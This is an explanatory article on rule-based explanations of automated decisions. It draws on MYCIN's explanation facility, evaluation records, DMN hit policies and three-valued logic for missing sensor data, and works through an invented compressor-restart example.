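# Rule-based explanations of automated decisions

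## What it means to explain a decision by its rules

A rule-based explanation accounts for one automated decision by naming the documented rules that a program checked against the case and giving the result of each check. The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) wanted MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for infections, to account for its advice. They proposed in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that if the rules contain enough information to show why the program acted, "an explanation can consist of printing each rule that was used".

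### A compressor restart

Take an invented case. An operator asks an advisory system whether a gas compressor may restart. The plant's engineers have given the system four rules:

- R1: Oil pressure of at least 1.5 bar and oil temperature of at least 35 °C mean that lubrication is ready.
- R2: Vibration above 7.1 mm/s blocks restart.
- R3: Gas detector A or gas detector B above 20% of the explosive limit (the lowest concentration at which the gas can ignite) blocks restart.
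- R4: The compressor may restart if lubrication is ready and neither R2 nor R3 is met.

Oil pressure is 1.8 bar, oil temperature 38 °C and vibration 4.2 mm/s. Detector A reads 5%. Detector B sends no signal. The operator sees this report:

| Rule | Condition | Data | Result of condition | Result of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Oil pressure at least 1.5 bar | 1.8 bar | met | met |
| | Oil temperature at least 35 °C | 38 °C | met | |
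| R2 | Vibration above 7.1 mm/s | 4.2 mm/s | not met | not met |
| R3 | Detector A above 20% | 5% | not met | undecidable |
| | Detector B above 20% | no signal | undecidable | |
| R4 | Lubrication ready | from R1 | met | undecidable |
| | No vibration block | from R2 | met | |
| | No gas block | from R3 | undecidable | |

Outcome: no permission to restart. Basis: fallback policy.

"Undecidable" means only that the available data do not settle the condition. A reading from detector B would settle it at once.

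This refusal comes from a fallback policy rather than a blocking rule, since R2 is not met and nobody knows whether R3 is. A fallback policy is a standing instruction for cases in which the rules give no permission. At this plant, it keeps the compressor off unless R4 is met. The detector has failed and somebody has to repair it, whereas if R3 were met, there would be gas around the machine and somebody would have to find the leak. An operator who saw only "restart refused" on the screen could not tell which of these was needed.

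Fallback policies often go unwritten. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, found one while turning EU rules on police data into a form a computer can check. One article allows the processing of sensitive personal data "only" under certain conditions, which implies that it is otherwise forbidden. They wrote that prohibition into their system as a separate rule, with the article's permission as an exception, so a default refusal is based on a named rule. The compressor's engineers would benefit from writing their policy down in the same way.

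### The parts of a rule and the program that checks it

A rule states that if certain conditions hold, a conclusion or action follows. A condition is one test inside a rule, such as "oil pressure of at least 1.5 bar" in R1. Its threshold, the value at which the result changes, is 1.5 bar. The wording determines whether a reading exactly at the threshold meets the condition. "At least 1.5" includes a reading of exactly 1.5, while "above 7.1" excludes a reading of exactly 7.1. Programmers sometimes write these boundaries in odd ways. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) uses a loan example for demonstration, in which one rule refuses applicants whose debt-to-income ratio is greater than 0.349999, in effect 0.35 or more.

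In logic, such a test is a predicate, an expression that becomes true or false once data fills the gap in it. For example, "Vibration above 7.1 mm/s" is false for a reading of 4.2 mm/s. Without a reading, it is neither true nor false, which is why the report includes a third result.

A Boolean combination joins predicates by "and", "or" and "not". R1 uses "and", R3 uses "or", and R4 uses "and" together with "not". If one puts the contents of the first three rules into R4, the whole test for permission reads:

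(pressure ≥ 1.5 and temperature ≥ 35) and not (vibration > 7.1) and not (A > 20 or B > 20)

The last bracket is equivalent to "A ≤ 20 and B ≤ 20", because an "or" statement is false only when both its parts are false. R3 contains an "or", so one high reading is enough to block the restart, but permission needs a reading of 20 or below from both detectors. A single detector that gives no reading can therefore prevent the restart.

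Rules used in actual plants have much the same structure. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 118 rules for 16 types of equipment, including boilers, chillers and air handlers. Each condition is a true-or-false test on a sensor reading or on the state of the equipment, such as whether a temperature is above 80 °F. Each rule combines its conditions in a tree of "and", "or" and sometimes "not", and fires when the tree as a whole is true. Unlike the compressor rules, these rules also include a duration, so the conditions may have to hold for, say, two hours before the rule fires.

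The number of rules a report lists depends partly on how the rule writers divided the conditions among rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains that the if-part of a MYCIN rule was always a list of conditions joined by "and", and any item could be a group joined by "or". Deeper nesting was not allowed, so someone who wanted "A and (B or (C and D))" had to write two rules, one with A and B and one with A, C and D. Any Boolean combination can be split this way. The plant's engineers could have split R3 into one rule for each detector, and the operator would then have seen one rule not met and one undecidable, with the same permission as before.

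The four rules together are the rule base, the full set of documented rules that the system may use. The rule base exists independently of any particular case. The rule engine is the program that checks rules from the rule base against a case and draws the conclusions. For rules that end in an action, a W3C working draft of a web standard (2009) describes a loop in which the engine matches the rules' conditions against the current data, selects one of the matching rules, carries out its action, and starts again with the changed data. Selection matters because several rules can match at once, and the engine may never carry out some of them.

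An applied rule is one that the engine evaluated on the case, whatever the result. A fired rule is an applied rule whose combined conditions held, so the engine drew its conclusion. All four compressor rules were applied, but only R1 fired.

That is a problem for the 1977 proposal, at least in its simplest form. A printout of the rules that fired would show the operator that lubrication is ready, which is true but unhelpful. Scott and colleagues saw this problem. They wanted an explanation program to handle questions such as why the system failed to make a certain decision and why it did not use a certain piece of information. Answering those questions requires the negative and open results as well.

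Such results belong in the evaluation record, which lists the rules applied, the data each one used, and the result of each condition. The operator's table is a readable version of such a record. Engines do not necessarily keep one by default. IBM's *Execution trace for execution Java API* describes a trace that the developer has to configure before the engine runs, using separate settings to choose what to keep about the rules that executed and the rules that did not.

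### Two requirements

An explanation by documented rules requires that the rules were written down before the case arose and that the report gives the result of each relevant condition. It is easy to tell a plausible story in terms of rules after a decision has been made, but that story may not meet these requirements.

The date matters because a reader cannot tell an accurate record made after the decision from a rationalisation. Suppose a shift supervisor refuses the restart on a hunch, then searches the manual for a rule that fits. The rule may be a good one, but it did not guide the refusal. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) draws on the principle in American administrative law that courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied later with suspicion. Brandes concludes that, for decisions in general, the deciding body should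 in practice make the record when it issues the decision.

Rules written in advance are a further safeguard because they limit the reasons that can be given for a decision. Nobody at the plant can move the vibration threshold from 7.1 to 4.0 to justify today's refusal without leaving a trace in the rule base. Reliability engineers, system administrators and a committee on rule logic developed the building rules that De Silva and colleagues used. They started from published engineering guidelines and worked for several years, before any particular alarm occurred.

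The same requirement excludes rules that a method infers from the behaviour of a trained model, because no one wrote them down beforehand. Much of the technical literature, including *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), calls these inferred rules "rule-based explanations".

An explanation should include condition results so that readers can check the decision. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write a rule-governed decision as D(x) = A(C(x)), where x is the case, C(x) is the list of results for its conditions, and A is the function by which the rule turns that list into a decision. With A and C(x), a reader can work out D(x) independently and compare it with what the system did. The rule's name and the outcome are not enough for this check. "Relevant" conditions are those in any rule on which the outcome depends. In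 the compressor case, these are all the rows in the table, because R4 draws on the other three rules.

Commercial engines have not always shown why a rule matched. In 2024, users of one IBM product argued about this at length on a forum. Khanna (2024), in *Rule Introspection in ODM*, reported that rule authors in one organisation had been asking for more than fifteen years why a given rule had matched. The stored log recorded only which rules had matched and which had not. That would be enough for a rule with a single condition, but Khanna had more than 3,000 rules, which used 30 to 40 attributes each on average, in various mixtures of "all of these" and "any of these". Staff who had to act on a match could not see what had caused it.

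Several people on the forum advised splitting every "or" into separate rules or into the rows of a decision table. Camunda's *DMN Decision Table Rule* defines a row as satisfied only if every condition in it is satisfied, so a satisfied row shows which conditions held. But splitting can change what the rules do. Guilhem Molines, who answered on the vendor's side, gave the example of a $10 coupon for customers who live in Atlanta or earn over $100,000. If that rule is split in two, a customer who meets both conditions can collect two coupons. Molines acknowledged that the product had no easy solution yet. It seems better to have the engine record the result of each condition than to rewrite thousands of rules so that their names can serve as reasons.

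Institutions that must give people reasons can also name a rule without explaining why it applies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict somebody's content, including why the content falls under the rule they cite. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms in the public database. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding, but the practice appears to be common.

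### Other ways to explain, and what a rule report is for

Feature-importance scores assign each input a share of responsibility for the outcome, such as a large share for detector B and a small one for vibration, but they give no threshold that a reader could check. Explanations by example present similar past cases, such as last month's refused restarts. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) points out that the reader must infer the rule from these cases. A counterfactual gives a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome. For example, the compressor could have restarted if detector B had reported 20% or less.

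Counterfactuals are fairly easy to derive from documented rules. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp and Sadeghi, 2025) generates them for rule-based smart environments, and anyone can read the counterfactual about detector B from the compressor table.

The most immediate use of a rule report is to check the decision. The operator can compare the reported 1.8 bar with the gauge, and an engineer can go through the logic line by line. Scott and colleagues expected medical experts to check MYCIN this way and find where its knowledge needed refining.

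Contesting a decision takes more, because the person affected must identify what they dispute, which may be a reading, the way the engine applied a rule to the case, or the rule itself. Brandes points out that no one can contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. The operator might argue that a measurement from a hand-held gas meter should stand in for detector B, but that argument would make no sense to someone who knew only that the system had refused.

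Auditors later review many decisions together. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on business processes that run themselves, lists rule execution logs among the things that auditors and compliance officers need, whereas a loan applicant needs a simple account of the outcome in ordinary language. One evaluation record can supply both. In IBM's tutorial *Task 6*, the reader opens the stored trace of a single decision to find out why an application rejected a loan.

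Explanations may be most useful for repair, since a repair improves later decisions too. Seneviratne and colleagues built their explanations mainly for the people who maintain the rules. Their trace of a refused loan goes from the refusal back to a monthly debt of $2,000 and a monthly income of $5,000, a ratio of 0.40. An engineer who sees that ratio beside the threshold can ask whether the threshold is too strict. At the compressor, the rules may be fine, and the technician can see from the row marked "no signal" which detector to replace.

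## The rule base and the rules applied to a case

An engineer can find out what could ever block the compressor by reading its four rules, even while the machine is idle. To find out what blocked it this morning, the engineer also needs this morning's evaluation record. The rule base alone is enough to answer "What rules do you have?" but not the similar-sounding question "What did you do with them here?" The Stanford team that built MYCIN wanted the program to answer both, and their work is still a good illustration of what each answer requires.

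### What MYCIN stored

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of their 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic knowledge. Static knowledge is what the program has before a consultation begins. It includes facts, such as which body sites are normally sterile, and the rules specialists supplied. Dynamic knowledge builds up during one consultation and consists of the physician's answers and the conclusions the program has drawn from them.

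When asked in general how it decides that an organism is a contaminant (a microbe that got into the sample by accident), MYCIN listed ten rules by number and offered to print them. One of them, RULE006, concludes that an organism is a contaminant, with a certainty factor of 0.8, if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism is definitely one of three named types. The certainty factor expresses how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. The list of ten rules would be the same for every patient. But when a user asked about one particular organism, the program replied that it had never had any reason to find out whether that organism was a contaminant.

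To ask about a consultation, a user had to name the item concerned, such as ORGANISM-1. The program treated any question without such a name as one about its general knowledge.

MYCIN kept a history tree, an early form of evaluation record, to answer questions about a consultation. Each node stood for a goal, such as finding the identity of ORGANISM-1, and recorded any question the program had asked the physician and the rules it had tried. Each rule was marked with either success or the reason for failure, for example "failed, clause 1" ("clause" was MYCIN's word for a condition). If a rule required a fact that the program did not yet have, finding that fact became a new goal further down the tree. In the published example, RULE003 could identify the organism but required its category. The program could use RULE037 to find the category, but first had to establish whether the patient had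 caught the infection in hospital, so it asked the physician.

### WHY and HOW

Physicians could move around this tree with two commands, WHY and HOW, which grew out of a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account from the same project, recounts that Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added HOW and the history tree.

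The WHY command moved up the tree. When the program asked whether the infection was hospital-acquired, a physician who typed WHY learned that the answer would help determine the organism's category. The reply listed three conditions of RULE037 already established (the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and the one still open. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule would place the organism among the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY went one level higher and showed that the program would use the category to identify the organism.

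The HOW command moved down the chain of reasoning, from a conclusion to its grounds. When asked about the organism's use of oxygen, the program cited RULE027 and the certainty that rule had contributed. When asked about the Gram stain, a laboratory test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. That reply was useful because a physician who had typed the wrong answer could find the mistake there.

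### Why a rule contributed nothing

Both commands follow rules that the program was using. Questions such as "why did you rule out streptococcus?" are harder to answer, because the tree has no entry for a conclusion that the program never drew. MYCIN therefore had to search the rule base for every rule that could have led to the conclusion, then check the history tree to see what had happened to each one.

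For streptococcus there was only one such rule, RULE033. Its second clause required a coccus, a round bacterium. The program reported that this clause was "already known to be false for ORGANISM-1, so the rule was never tried". When the user asked about the shape, the program replied that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

The examples that Scott and colleagues printed contain five different reasons why a rule contributed nothing:

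| Reason | Example from MYCIN |
|---|---|
| The program tried the rule, and a clause failed | RULE159 failed at clause 1, which required a suspicion that the organism was a certain *Corynebacterium* |
| A clause was already known to be false | RULE033 required a coccus, and the organism was a rod |
| No goal called for the rule | RULE109 helps to decide whether an organism is a contaminant, and the program never needed to know |
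| The answer was already certain | RULE178 could have shown that the culture came from a sterile source, which was no longer in doubt |
| Using the rule would have been circular | RULE112 needed the organism's identity, which the program was trying to find |

The program applied RULE159, but the rule did not fire. It did not apply RULE109, RULE178 or RULE112 at all, so the fact that they did not fire is no evidence that their conditions were false. Every condition of RULE109 might have held for this patient. RULE033 is a borderline case because the program had a result for one of its conditions but skipped the rule. A record limited to the rules the program formally tried would omit RULE033 and, as a result, the only answer to the question about streptococcus.

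The reasons can also depend on each other. One user asked whether the program had found out about the patient's blood count. It had not, because only RULE109 used the count, and only to settle whether the organism was a contaminant. The user then asked why it had not mattered whether the organism was a contaminant. Six rules had this among their conditions, but none had succeeded, and RULE159 had failed at its first clause. The user learned from a third question that the program's leading candidate was *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.74, not the *Corynebacterium* that the clause required. The blood count was therefore missing because of the program's judgement about which organism was present. The user could not have learned this from any single rule, and even with the history tree had to ask three questions and pick two rules by number.

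The circular case involves a longer chain. To identify the organism, the program tried RULE021, which required an earlier organism that might be the same. RULE005 could find one but required information on how the organism used oxygen. RULE031 could determine that from the category, and RULE112 could determine the category from the organism's identity. The program detected the loop, left out RULE112, and offered to print the whole chain. The fault, if it is one, is in how the rules fit together, so an engineer reading RULE112 alone would see nothing wrong with it.

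A system that records only successes cannot give such answers. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* describes a translation program that stored one event for each grammar rule it successfully applied. The stored events were enough to explain why the English word "activate" had become a particular Malay verb. Explaining why some other rule had not applied required explaining the control strategy, the procedure by which the program chooses its next rule. Tong notes that where this strategy is implicit, programmers have to build its explanation into the engine by hand. MYCIN's programmers did something similar, writing a separate routine for each type of question and building in the necessary information about how the program tried rules and how rules could fail.

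According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN also ignored earlier questions in its explanations and sometimes misinterpreted what the user wanted to know. It lacked the medical reasons behind its rules, a gap that Clancey analysed in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

### How the engine's procedure shapes the record

"No goal called for it" can explain why a rule was not used only if the engine works from goals. MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a question, looked for rules whose conclusions would answer it, and then tried to establish those rules' conditions, using further rules if necessary. It never considered rules unrelated to the question. A forward-chaining engine starts from the data and repeats the W3C draft's loop of matching and firing rules until nothing new follows or it reaches a goal. Its record is naturally a sequence of firings,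 and a rule is missing from that sequence because its conditions did not hold or because the engine stopped or chose another rule first.

Where the engine stops matters even more to the reader. Suppose that the compressor's vibration had been 9.0 mm/s and that detector B was still dead. A backward-chaining engine starts with its goal, permission to restart, finds R4 and checks its conditions in order. Lubrication is ready, but vibration is above 7.1 mm/s, so R2 blocks the restart, R4 fails and the engine stops before it gets to R3. As a result, the record contains nothing about the dead detector. The mechanics spend a day on the vibration, request another restart, and only then find out that they also need a new detector.

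Forward chaining alone does not fix this, because an engine may also stop partway through a rule. If the oil is both cold and under low pressure, R1 fails on pressure, and the engine may never test the temperature.

Stopping early saves computation, and in MYCIN's case it spared the physician questions whose answers would have made no difference. It becomes a problem when a report leaves the untested conditions blank or, worse, lists them as "not met". The report needs a separate entry for "not evaluated", which differs from "undecidable" because the data may well settle a condition that the engine never tested. In the compressor example, the readings are already available, so it would be even better to finish the remaining checks after the decision and mark those results as ones the engine did not use.

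### When several rows match

Rule order can change the decision as well as the record. This is easiest to see in decision tables. Each row is a rule, with some columns for conditions and others for the result. If a case matches two rows with different results, someone must have decided in advance what happens. In Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the industry standards body Object Management Group (OMG), the table's hit policy specifies this.

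The following invented table sets the next inspection of the compressor:

| Row | Vibration | Running hours since service | Inspect within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 4.0 mm/s | any | 30 days |
| 2 | any | above 4,000 | 7 days |
| 3 | above 4.0 mm/s | above 4,000 | 1 day |

The machine vibrates at 4.2 mm/s and has run for 5,000 hours, so all three rows match. Version 1.5 of OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* standard (2024) defines seven hit policies. For policies that rank outputs, suppose the engineers have listed the outputs in the order 1 day, 7 days, 30 days.

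| Hit policy | What it does | Result for this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Allows no overlap between rows | The table is invalid |
| Any | Allows overlap only if the matching rows agree | Undefined, because they disagree |
| Priority | Returns the highest-ranked output | 1 day |
| First | Returns the first matching row | 30 days |
| Output order | Returns all matches, ranked by output | 1, 7, 30 |
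| Rule order | Returns all matches in row order | 30, 7, 1 |
| Collect | Returns all matches in no fixed order, or their sum, minimum, maximum or number | 1, 7 and 30 in any order; minimum 1 |

With the same rows and the same readings, the inspection is due tomorrow under Priority and in a month under First. A report that said only "row 1 matched" would be true under either policy. (Whether the rows contradict each other logically is a separate matter from how the engine chooses between them.)

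First also changes what a row means. Row 3 can match only if vibration is above 4.0 mm/s, and in that case row 1 also matches and comes earlier. Row 3 therefore never has any effect under First, although it looks like the most urgent rule in the table. Each row in such a table has an unwritten condition that no earlier row matched, and a full explanation of the result has to include it. In the standard, OMG acknowledges that First tables are still common but discourages them, warning that their dependence on row order makes them hard to check by hand. By default a DMN table is Unique, which avoids the problem because only one row can match.

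Missing data make First and Priority tables harder to follow. Suppose row 3 is moved to the top of the table, the hit policy is still First, and the running hours have not arrived. The top row cannot match without them, but the row for vibration alone can, so the engine returns 30 days. Once the running hours arrive as 5,000, the answer becomes 1 day. Wijngaard (2020), in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, complained to OMG about this behaviour, which is awkward for programs that collect inputs one at a time. Wijngaard proposed an eighth policy under which the engine would move past a row only once that row could no longer match, and would otherwise return nothing. OMG closed the issue without a change, on the grounds that each answer is correct for the data submitted at the time, which is a fair reading of the standard. But someone who sees only the two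 answers will probably suspect a fault, and only a record of the data behind each answer can show why they differ.

Products also differ in the policies they support and in their default behavior. Camunda's *decision table hit policy* lists five of the seven policies, without Priority and Output order. Red Hat's *Hit policies for guided decision tables* covers a different type of table, whose default lets several rows run and warns the author about conflicts. "Default policy" in a record therefore means little unless the record also identifies the product. The standard changes too. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the adoption date of both the formal version 1.6 and a beta of version 1.7.

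### What a re-run needs

Months later, an auditor may want to run a decision again and see whether the same result comes out. For the compressor's vibration check and its inspection table, the record would need entries like these:

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule identifier and version | R2, version 3, threshold 7.1 mm/s | The auditor may test an old case against a new threshold |
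| Input value, source and time | 4.2 mm/s, sensor on the drive-end bearing, 08:14 | Nobody can tell which of the day's readings the engine used |
| Result of each condition | Vibration above 7.1: not met | There is nothing to compare the new results with |
| Exceptions | Supervisor accepted a hand-held meter in place of detector B | The re-run refuses a restart that the plant allowed |
| Conflict policy | Inspection table: Priority, with 1 day ranked first | The same rows may give 30 days |

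The results of the conditions are worth storing because anyone with the rules and the inputs can recalculate them and compare. If the recalculated results differ from the stored ones, the record is wrong or incomplete, or the engine behaved differently when it made the decision.

The record should identify the version of the whole rule base, because the versions of single rules are not enough to answer "why didn't you" questions. If the engineers have added a fifth rule since the decision, an auditor who searches today's rule base may ask why the engine did not apply it, when the rule did not yet exist. IBM's *Execution trace API* lets a developer retrieve the exact version of the set of rules that ran, and the executed rules in order.

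The inputs are easier to lose. By default, the same IBM trace also stores the data objects that each executed rule worked on, but only if the software can convert them into a storable form. Otherwise the developer has to filter them out. IBM's *Setting ruleset monitoring options*, which describes an older version, lists filters that remove information about the engine's working data to improve performance. With such a filter, an auditor could find out that a vibration rule had run but not what the vibration reading was.

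Reasons attached to a rule can also be lost when the rule is applied. A DMN table may have a column for annotations, such as the regulation behind each row. However, OMG does not specify a standard way to retrieve the matching rows' annotations when the table runs, and leaves this to each product. An organisation that wants its reports to cite the regulation has to check that its engine outputs the annotation.

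### Using explanations to find errors in the rules

To help engineers find faults in a rule base, Seneviratne and colleagues add three kinds of explanation to the trace of a decision. A contextual explanation gives only the last rule and the facts that matched it. A contrastive explanation compares two cases with different outcomes. The program can also generate counterfactuals.

The loan example has three applicants, each with a monthly income of $5,000. Alex has a credit score of 680 and is refused because debts take up 40% of income. Beth owes less, $1,500 a month, but is refused for a credit score of 605. Charlie qualifies, with a score of 700 and debts of $1,000 a month. The contrastive view compares Alex with Charlie and lists every difference between them, including the 20 points in credit score. This can prompt an engineer to ask whether two fairly similar people should get different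 answers, but it does not show which difference led to the refusal.

The counterfactual has the same weakness. The program looks for the most similar approved applicant, Charlie, and presents Charlie's debts of $1,000 and score of 700 as the example to follow. The rule gives a much closer target. Its cut-off is about 35% of income, so Alex would get past it with a monthly debt just under $1,750. An engineer can learn more about the threshold from that figure than from Charlie's debts, and can calculate it from just the rule and Alex's data.

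The method also doesn't help when a faulty rule fails to produce a conclusion, a problem that MYCIN's designers had dealt with. The engineer begins by choosing a conclusion that the system has drawn, and the program retrieves its derivation. This works for Alex because the refusal is itself the conclusion of a rule. But if a badly written condition keeps a rule from ever firing, there is no derivation to retrieve, and the engineer has to notice the missing conclusion some other way. Seneviratne and colleagues demonstrate their method on the loan example and leave user studies to future work, so it is still unknown whether engineers find more errors with it than by reading the rules.

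## Conditions that are met, not met or undecidable

When detector B sends no signal, one of R3's two conditions is undecidable. The engine must still produce a result for R3 and for R4, which depends on R3. It therefore needs a fixed way to combine "undecidable" with "met" and "not met".

### Combining the three results

The logician Stephen Kleene introduced suitable tables in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, he wanted them for functions that have no output for some inputs. Database systems now use the same tables for missing entries.

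| and | met | undecidable | not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **met** | met | undecidable | not met |
| **undecidable** | undecidable | undecidable | not met |
| **not met** | not met | not met | not met |

| or | met | undecidable | not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **met** | met | met | met |
| **undecidable** | met | undecidable | undecidable |
| **not met** | met | undecidable | not met |

"Not" swaps met and not met, and leaves undecidable unchanged. The same rules work with numbers if met counts as 1, undecidable as ½ and not met as 0. "And" then takes the smallest value, "or" takes the largest, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

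In the original compressor case, the condition on detector A is 0 and the one on detector B is ½, so R3 is ½. R4 needs lubrication (1), no vibration block (1 − 0 = 1) and no gas block (1 − ½ = ½). The smallest of these is ½, so permission is undecidable, as in the operator's table. Changing one reading at a time gives:

| Change to the case | R2 (vibration) | R3 (gas) | R4 (permission) |
|---|---|---|---|
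| None | not met | undecidable | undecidable |
| Detector A reads 25% | not met | met | not met |
| Vibration is 8.0 mm/s | met | undecidable | not met |
| Detector B reads 12% | not met | not met | met |

With detector A at 25%, R3 is met even though B gives no reading, because one high reading is enough. With vibration at 8.0, R3 is undecidable, but R4 requires all its conditions to be met and one is not, so no reading from B could lead to permission. In both cases a blocking rule causes the refusal, and the fallback policy is not used. The report should still show B as undecidable so that someone repairs it before the next request.

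Logicians call these the strong Kleene tables. In the weak Kleene tables, a combination is undecidable whenever any part of it is. Under that rule, R4 would be undecidable even with vibration at 8.0, and the operator might wait for a new detector before learning that the compressor could not have restarted anyway.

The strong tables also ensure that more knowledge about the input never gives less knowledge about the output. *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics* (Console, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2016) makes this property the basis of its work on databases. If R4 is not met while B is silent, no later signal from B can reverse that, so the operator can act on the result at once. Decision tables with the First hit policy lack this property, as the inspection table showed when the running hours arrived late.

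### Why a condition may be undecidable

The simplest cause of an undecidable condition is a missing value, but a reading can also be too imprecise to decide it. If detector B works again and reads 19%, give or take 2 percentage points, the true concentration may be on either side of the 20% limit.

*Evaluation of Measurement Data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) explains how to calculate the probability that a measured quantity is within a limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability for an upper limit T is Φ((T − y)/u), where y is the best estimate, u is the standard uncertainty, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations. If the "2" stands for two standard uncertainties, u is 1 and the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. There is then roughly one chance in six that the gas is above the limit.

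A plant can handle this with guard bands, which are ranges next to the limit where the engine does not simply compare the reading with the limit. With a band of 2 percentage points below the limit, only a reading of 18% or less counts as "not above 20%", and the chance that the true value is nevertheless above 20% is at most 2.3%. With another band of 2 percentage points above the limit, only a reading of 22% or more counts as "above 20%". Any reading in between, including the 19%, leaves the condition undecidable. JCGM deals mainly with accept-or-reject decisions, for which one band is enough, but it mentions a further measurement as another possible decision. With both bands, the engine has a defined range in which to request one.

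The width and side of a band depend on which mistake is worse. JCGM discusses a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver they fine was speeding, they can only fine drivers whose reading is at least about 107 km/h. A doubtful reading therefore counts in the driver's favour, whereas at the compressor it counts against restarting. These are policy choices, so the bands belong in the rule base beside the 20% limit. Without them, a reader of the report would see a reading of 19% next to a limit of 20% and reasonably conclude that the engine had made a mistake.

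The record should also include the probability, because the three results cannot express it. Readings of 18.1% and 21.9% are both undecidable, though the true value is about 97% likely to be within the limit for the first and about 3% likely for the second. Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-Valued Logics for Incomplete Information and Epistemic Logic*, likewise found that three-valued logics can express only limited information about uncertainty.

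Evidence can also conflict. Suppose that detector A reads 5% while a hand-held meter beside it reads 30%, and B still gives no reading. Classical logic can't handle this conflict, because any statement follows from a contradiction. For computers that collect information from several people, Nuel Belnap recommended a logic with four values: true, false, neither and both. A condition is "neither" if there is no information about it, and "both" if the sources disagree.

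Even here, a conflict can disappear when the engine combines conditions. With A at "both" and B at "neither", the four-valued table for "or" makes R3 true, because one source reports gas and no source rules out gas at detector B. Somebody who read only the result of R3 would look for a leak without knowing that one of two instruments must be wrong. An engine with three results can instead mark the condition on A as undecidable, provided it stores both readings.

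Vague words cause a different problem. Suppose that a new rule requires a "reasonable" cooling period after a hot stop. Ten seconds is clearly too short and a day is clearly long enough, but nobody can name the minute at which the answer changes, and measuring the time more precisely would not help. One solution is to let a person decide. The directive behind the police-data system of Bouche-Pillon and colleagues allows the processing of sensitive data only where "strictly necessary", and the program takes necessity as a true-or-false input. The rule then gives a definite result, but only because someone has already made the hardest judgement in the case and entered it as data. The report should therefore identify who made that judgement.

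Sometimes all the data are present but no rule covers the case. For example, the operator might ask whether the compressor may run at half speed, but none of the four rules has a conclusion about speed. More sensor data would not help, because the rule base lacks the necessary rule. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have a separate answer for such requests, namely that the situation lies outside the scope of the regulations.

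### Where the tables are too cautious

The statement "B is above 20% or B is not above 20%" is true for every possible reading. But while B gives no reading, both halves are undecidable, so the table for "or" makes the whole statement undecidable. The table combines only the results of the two halves, so it doesn't reflect that both depend on the same reading.

Nobody would write such a rule, but two sensible rules can have the same effect. Suppose that the plant adds these:

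- R5: With inlet air at 0 °C or below, the oil pump must run before restart.
- R6: With inlet air above 0 °C and a standstill of more than 24 hours, the oil pump must run before restart.

If the compressor has stood still for 48 hours and the inlet thermometer is broken, the pump must run, because R5 requires it in freezing air and R6 requires it in warmer air. According to the tables, however, it is undecidable whether the pump must run. R5 is undecidable, and so is R6, because its temperature condition is undecidable and its other condition is met.

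The remedy is to check every possible completion, meaning every way of filling in the missing data. If the rules give the same result for all of them, the engine can adopt that result. Database researchers call such results certain answers. The pump example has only two completions to check, because the result depends only on whether the temperature is above or below 0 °C.

The pump must run although neither R5 nor R6 fired, so the report cannot give a single rule as the basis. It has to set out both cases and show that the pump must run in each.

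Checking completions can take a lot of computation, because their number doubles with every missing yes-or-no fact. Ten missing facts give 1,024 completions, and thirty give more than a billion. Deciding whether a Boolean formula is true under every completion is coNP-complete in general. One completion that makes the formula false proves that it is not always true, but there is no known method that quickly confirms every formula that is always true. Console and colleagues give the same complexity for certain answers to database queries, and consider exact answers infeasible to compute for databases of typical size.

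A single machine with two failed sensors is a much smaller problem. The engine can also apply Kleene's tables first, because they never give a wrong "met" or "not met" when a value is missing, and then check completions only for the results they leave undecided. That check is often unnecessary, because the tables already give the exact answer if each unsettled condition appears only once in a formula and could be met or not met independently of the others. This is true of R1 to R4.

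After such a check, "undecidable" also means that the missing information affects the decision. The operator knows this for R4 because one completion gives permission and another refuses it. In *Do We Need Many-valued Logics for Incomplete Information?* (2019), Console, Guagliardo and Libkin distinguish six states of knowledge about a statement, including "true in some cases and false in others" and "true in at least one case, perhaps in all".

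Six values would let a report give more detail, but some ordinary laws of logic would no longer hold. In the six-valued tables, "A and A" can be less informative than A. The three researchers prove that Kleene's logic is the largest part of their system that contains "always true" and still allows two rewritings: "A and A" as A, and "A and (B or C)" as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Rule writers use the second whenever they split a rule in two. With Kleene's tables, the split cannot change the result for a case with missing data, which seems a good reason to keep three values and store the details separately.

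### Counting missing data as failure

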